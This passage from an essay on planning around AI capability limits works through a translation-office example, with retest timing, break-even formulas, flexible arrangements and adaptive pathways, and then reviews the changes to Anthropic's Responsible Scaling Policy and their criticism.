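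Their best example is the oil company Shell, which was considering a very expensive platform in a North Atlantic gas field. The platform would pay only if gas prices stayed high, and prices might fall if European countries stopped limiting their purchases of Soviet gas. Shell's planners imagined the Soviet Union opening up and listed politicians who might bring that about, including Mikhail Gorbachev. The company cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, Shell could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

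The RAND researchers chose this success story to illustrate their method. They admit that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works. They tested whether planners found the method useful, which is a rather weak test. Still, the method doesn't require a forecast of when a limit will fall, and forecasters have been poor at predicting when AI will gain particular abilities.

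### Writing the limit down

Suppose a translation office works from German into English. An AI system translates letters and brochures, while eight people translate legal texts, because the system made too many serious mistakes in those. The office is about to give its legal translators four-year contracts and buy software designed for translating by hand. Both decisions rest on the statement that the system cannot translate legal texts. The manager could turn that into a record like this one, whose figures are invented:

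| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Limit | The system cannot translate commercial leases to the office's standard |
| Date | 12 October 2026 |
| Model and set-up | Supplier's version 4.2, with the office's glossary but no client files |
| Task set | 300 clauses from recent leases, none of them published |
| Standard | At most 3 clauses with an error that changes someone's rights or duties, which is what the office's own translators score |
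| Result | 21 clauses with such an error |
| Retest | 12 January 2027, or within a week of any new version |

The marker should not know who translated which clause, since translators whose jobs depend on the system failing have a reason to mark it strictly. The manager should record the number of errors, not just a pass or fail, because a drop from 21 to 9 would give her some warning. She should also be careful with a narrow pass, because three faulty clauses in 300 could easily come from a system whose true error rate is anywhere between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent. She might ask for two passes in a row on fresh clauses before changing anything.

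The plan also depends on other assumptions. Some clients need a translation signed by a sworn translator, and they will need it for as long as courts require the signature, however good machine translation gets. A proposal to change the court rules would be a sign that this may change. The office also relies on its supplier to keep offering the model that translates letters, although suppliers withdraw models at short notice.

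The office can influence whether some of these assumptions hold, though it cannot slow down AI. It could negotiate for the right to test each new version before the supplier switches off the old one. If it would rather have cheap legal translation than protect the current arrangement, it could also help the limit fall sooner by improving its glossary and giving the system access to client files.

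The manager can then use the timing test to decide which hedges can wait. Moving freelance translators from long contracts to short ones can wait, because it takes about three months and falling error counts will probably give that much warning. The office has to hedge the four-year contracts before signing them, because no later warning will help. Teaching the translators to advise clients on differences between German and English contract law might take two years, which is longer than the warning any retest is likely to give, so the manager should start now if she wants that hedge.

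Dewar warns that people tend to forget a plan's assumptions once the plan succeeds and becomes routine. After a few good years, everyone at the office may have forgotten that people translate the leases because of a test in October 2026, so the retest date serves as a reminder.

### How long does a limit have to last?

Building an arrangement around a limit can be worthwhile even if the limit is sure to fall one day. Suppose the office's specialised arrangement earns g = £100,000 a year more than a looser one that would work whether or not machines could translate leases. Once machines can translate them, the office loses £300,000 a year to cheaper competitors until it notices the change, and then pays C = £250,000 to rebuild.

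Let h be the yearly rate at which the limit falls, and d the average delay in noticing, in years. The limit lasts 1/h years on average, so the arrangement earns g/h before it falls and costs C + 300,000·d afterwards. It pays if

h < g / (C + 300,000·d)

With yearly retests, the limit may fall at any time between two tests, so the office notices half a year late on average. The break-even rate is then 100,000 / 400,000 = 0.25, which means the limit has to last four years on average. With quarterly retests, the average delay drops to an eighth of a year, the break-even rate rises to about 0.35, and an average life of 2.9 years is enough. At that rate, the limit has about a 65 per cent chance of falling within three years. The office can therefore reasonably build on a limit that will probably be gone in three years, provided it notices the change quickly.

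The formula depends on some simplifications. It treats h as constant, ignores interest, and assumes that retests are free and never wrong. Ignoring interest does little harm here. In any month before the limit falls, the office earns a month's gain and runs a month's risk of the loss, and discounting shrinks both by about the same amount. (It would matter more if the arrangement had a large upfront cost.)

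The constant rate is a worse approximation. A system that made 21 errors last year and makes 5 now is much more likely to pass next year than one that still makes 21, so the manager should raise h as the error count falls.

Retests also cost money. Moving from yearly to quarterly tests shortens the average delay by 0.375 years, which saves £112,500 each time a limit falls. If h is 0.25, the saving averages about £28,000 a year, so the three extra tests are worthwhile if each costs less than about £9,400. More generally, if one test costs r and the loss while nobody notices is L a year, the total cost is lowest with a test every √(2r / (h·L)) years. For r = £5,000, h = 0.25 and L = £300,000, that is about four and a half months.

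Testing more often can also make the tests worse. Anthropic used to assess its models for dangerous abilities every three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), this forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods, and in October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months.

The hardest number to estimate is h. The 2016 survey of researchers listed 32 tasks, and by Levermore's count AI had met ten of them six and a half years later, which gives a rough starting estimate of 0.06 a year if the rate is constant. At that rate, the office's arrangement pays comfortably. But the list included physical tasks such as folding laundry and running races, while the progress that came faster than forecasters expected has mostly involved language models. The rate for a translation office is therefore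 probably higher, though nobody can say with much confidence whether it is 0.15 or 0.5.

### Planning without knowing the rate

One response is to pay for flexibility. Suppose the office could use one-year contracts and software that works with or without a machine draft. This arrangement earns only £70,000 a year more than the loose one, but costs £50,000 to rebuild instead of £250,000. With quarterly retests, the average yearly results while the limit lasts, after allowing for the eventual loss, are:

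| Yearly rate h | Specialised arrangement | Flexible arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | £85,600 | £65,600 |
| 0.15 | £56,900 | £56,900 |
| 0.25 | £28,100 | £48,100 |
| 0.50 | −£43,800 | £26,300 |

The manager no longer needs to know h precisely. She only has to judge whether it is above or below 0.15, which means whether the limit will last less or more than about seven years on average. If she can't tell, the flexible arrangement is safer, because at worst it earns £30,000 a year less than the other. She pays that £30,000 every year to keep her options open, even if the limit never falls. An office that keeps every option open could pay so much for flexibility that it earns nothing from any of its options.

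Robust decision making takes the same comparison much further. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes running a model hundreds to thousands of times to see how plans perform across a range of plausible futures rather than in one best estimate. For the office, a computer could vary the gain, rebuilding cost, delay and loss as well as h, and the manager would look for the conditions under which each plan fails. Her small table already shows that the specialised arrangement stops being worthwhile at a rate of 0.35, while the flexible one remains worthwhile up to 0.8.

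The cost of this method is mostly in building the model and paying people who can interpret the results. That expense is easy to justify for a reservoir or a national training scheme, but a small office will do well enough with a spreadsheet. Running a model thousands of times also cannot reveal a danger that nobody put into it. If the manager forgot that the supplier might withdraw its system, the system would remain available in every simulated future.

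Adaptive pathways are more useful when a plan involves several decisions over time. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) proposes that planners set a long-term aim, commit only to short-term actions, and agree on a framework for choosing later ones. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) explains that any action may stop achieving its aim as conditions change, a moment called an adaptation tipping point. Planners draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map, showing where they can change from one to another, and choose which signals will prompt a change.

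The office's map could be quite short:

| Arrangement for leases | Signal to change | Where to go next |
|---|---|---|
| People translate | The system meets the standard in two tests running | Trial of both methods side by side |
| The system drafts, people check everything | Checked leases are no better than unchecked ones | People check a sample |
| The system translates, people check a sample | Errors in the sample exceed the standard, or the supplier withdraws the system | Back to people translating |

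Drawing the map makes it easier to see which decisions would close a route. If the office lets all its legal translators go when it starts checking only samples, it can no longer take the route in the last row. The map requires fewer resources than a large simulation, but somebody has to update it and watch the signals for years, and the office has to maintain routes it may never use.

### When to wait for proof

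All these calculations concern an office that relies on a machine's weakness for too long. An office can also rely on an ability the machine does not yet have, as Commonwealth Bank did when it announced job cuts before it knew whether its voice bot had reduced the number of calls.

Suppose a supplier claims that its new version translates leases as well as people do. If the claim is true, switching saves the office £10,000 a month. If it is false and the office has already let its translators go, putting things right costs £250,000. A three-month trial would show whether the claim is true, but if it is, the office loses £30,000 in savings by waiting. Let q be the chance that the claim is false. The office should run the trial before switching if 250,000·q is greater than 30,000·(1 − q), which it is whenever q is above about 11 per cent.

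The right plan depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For internal emails, where a bad translation causes a minute's confusion, it makes sense to switch to AI translation at once and switch back if it goes badly. An office that demands three months of proof for everything will be late to every useful tool and slower to learn where the tools fail.

During the trial, a person and the system each translate every new lease, but at first clients receive only the human version. A reviewer marks both translations, along with a copy of the system's draft that a person has corrected, without knowing which is which. The corrected copy shows whether checking improves the draft. If the system does well, the office can send clients the system's translations of a few low-risk leases, then more.

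Such trials take longer than people expect when errors are rare. If the reviewer finds no serious error in n leases, the manager can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n, so after 300 clean leases it could still be as high as 1 per cent. If the office's translators make a serious error in one lease in 500, the manager would need about 1,500 clean leases to show that the system is at least as good. Few offices translate that many in three months, so the manager may have to test single clauses or choose difficult passages. Some mistakes will emerge only years later, when a tenant and a landlord go to court, which is a reason to keep the originals and a record of who or what translated them.

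Running two arrangements costs more than running either alone, so the manager should set the end date and the pass mark before the trial starts. Otherwise, a manager who likes the new system can stop the trial after a good week, and one who dislikes it can keep extending it.

### Which human skills to keep

A fallback skill is worth maintaining if the office might need it suddenly and could not buy or rebuild it in time. If the system fails on a Monday, letters and brochures can wait or go to a freelancer, but a court filing due on Wednesday cannot, and learning to translate one takes years. The office should therefore keep people who can translate legal texts from scratch, but it need not maintain their skill at looking up terms quickly.

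The number of translators to keep depends on how much of the work cannot wait. If the office handles 200 legal texts a month but only 20 have deadlines within a week, two or three translators may be enough for an emergency.

The translators also need practice, so each might translate one contract a month without AI, much as van de Sande and colleagues recommended for doctors. This would take each translator perhaps a day. It would also produce human translations that no supplier has seen, which the office needs for its retests anyway. An arrangement with a second supplier is cheaper than keeping translators, and protects the office if the first supplier withdraws its model. It is less useful against mistakes, because two systems may well misread the same clause.

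Newcomers will not have learned to do the work by hand, a problem Bainbridge noticed in automated plants. An office that wants to be able to fall back on human translators in fifteen years therefore has to give trainees real contracts to translate, even when the system would translate them faster.

### Plans that outlast any forecast

A legal translator may train for five years and then work for another 35. Even if the limit falls at the slow rate of 0.06 a year, it has only about a 9 per cent chance of lasting those 40 years. At a rate of 0.25, it has a 29 per cent chance of lasting until the student graduates. Retesting can't solve this problem, because a student who learns in her fourth year that machines have caught up has already trained for three years.

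A training school therefore should not let a whole course depend on one limit. It can teach law, languages and drafting together at first and leave specialised translation until the last year, when it has more recent evidence. It can make each stage useful by itself, so that someone who leaves after three years has a qualification employers recognise. It can also set its intake every year instead of fixing it for ten.

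The country still has to choose how many translators to train, and training too few seldom costs the same as training too many. Suppose that each translator it lacks costs three times as much as each one it trains unnecessarily. The best intake then leaves a one-in-four chance of a shortage, because the expected cost of training one more person then equals the expected cost of not doing so. This is a reason not to stop training people for a profession because of one confident forecast. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists would have made sense only if a surplus had been the only danger.

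The calculation counts a surplus of graduates as a loss to the country, but most of the loss falls on the graduates themselves. A school that trains students for work on the assumption that machines will remain unable to do it should at least tell them so, for example by publishing the assumptions a course depends on with its description. A government that wants a reserve of trained people could pay to retrain them if they turn out not to be needed.

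### Promising in advance

Planners who cannot predict when AI will gain an ability may still be able to decide in advance how to respond, with a commitment of the form "if this ability appears, then we will do that". This lets people debate the response before anyone has money or pride at stake in a particular decision, and gives them time to prepare it. If the commitment is public, others can plan around it too.

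Anthropic adopted the best-known example in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached certain levels of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. The policy also implied that Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had adequate safeguards.

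Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) says the commitments had partly worked. They had led it to build programs that block dangerous requests about weapons, which it deployed in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

The signposts had worked less well. By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer use a model's inability as strong evidence that the risk was low. But the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time such studies finished. The company took the precautions anyway, but found that because it was uncertain, it had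 only a weak case for persuading governments or other companies to act.

Anthropic also doubted that it could keep the promise alone. It said the strongest safeguards might be impossible without help from governments, which had moved slowly. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy still commits Anthropic to delay if it has a significant lead in developing a highly capable model, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them.

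In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic compared the system's findings with those of outside testers, but the company itself set the goal and decided that it had been met.

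Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, were unhappy with the change at first but came to view it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they point out that earlier versions already let the company relax its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could have forced it to pause. They think it better to admit this than to keep a promise that nobody will honour. But they also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added reporting. They say a pause would have been a more credible sign than a report that the company thought the danger was serious.

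Other critics are harsher. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have concluded such promises from AI companies are worth nothing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but he concedes that people could easily get the impression it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his piece answers that Anthropic could have said from the start that its promise depended on what other companies did. That complaint seems fair, because an exception in a footnote does not help someone who has relied on the main promise.

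In November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic voluntarily slowed down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it paused general releases of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Its head, Dario Amodei, said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

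So a company can pause without having promised to. But nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on this pause, because the company chose when it would start and can choose when it ends. A promise made in advance lets other people rely on the response before they need it.

The translation office might word its own promise with Anthropic's difficulties in mind. It could promise to start a side-by-side trial within a month if the system makes serious errors no more often than the translators do in two consecutive tests. It can keep that promise whatever its competitors do, and an outside reviewer can decide whether the system has passed. If the two tests give conflicting results, the office can promise to run a larger one instead of arguing about what they mean. It could also promise that no translator will lose their job before the trial ends. That would cost a few months' wages at most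 and give the translators less reason to hope that the system fails.
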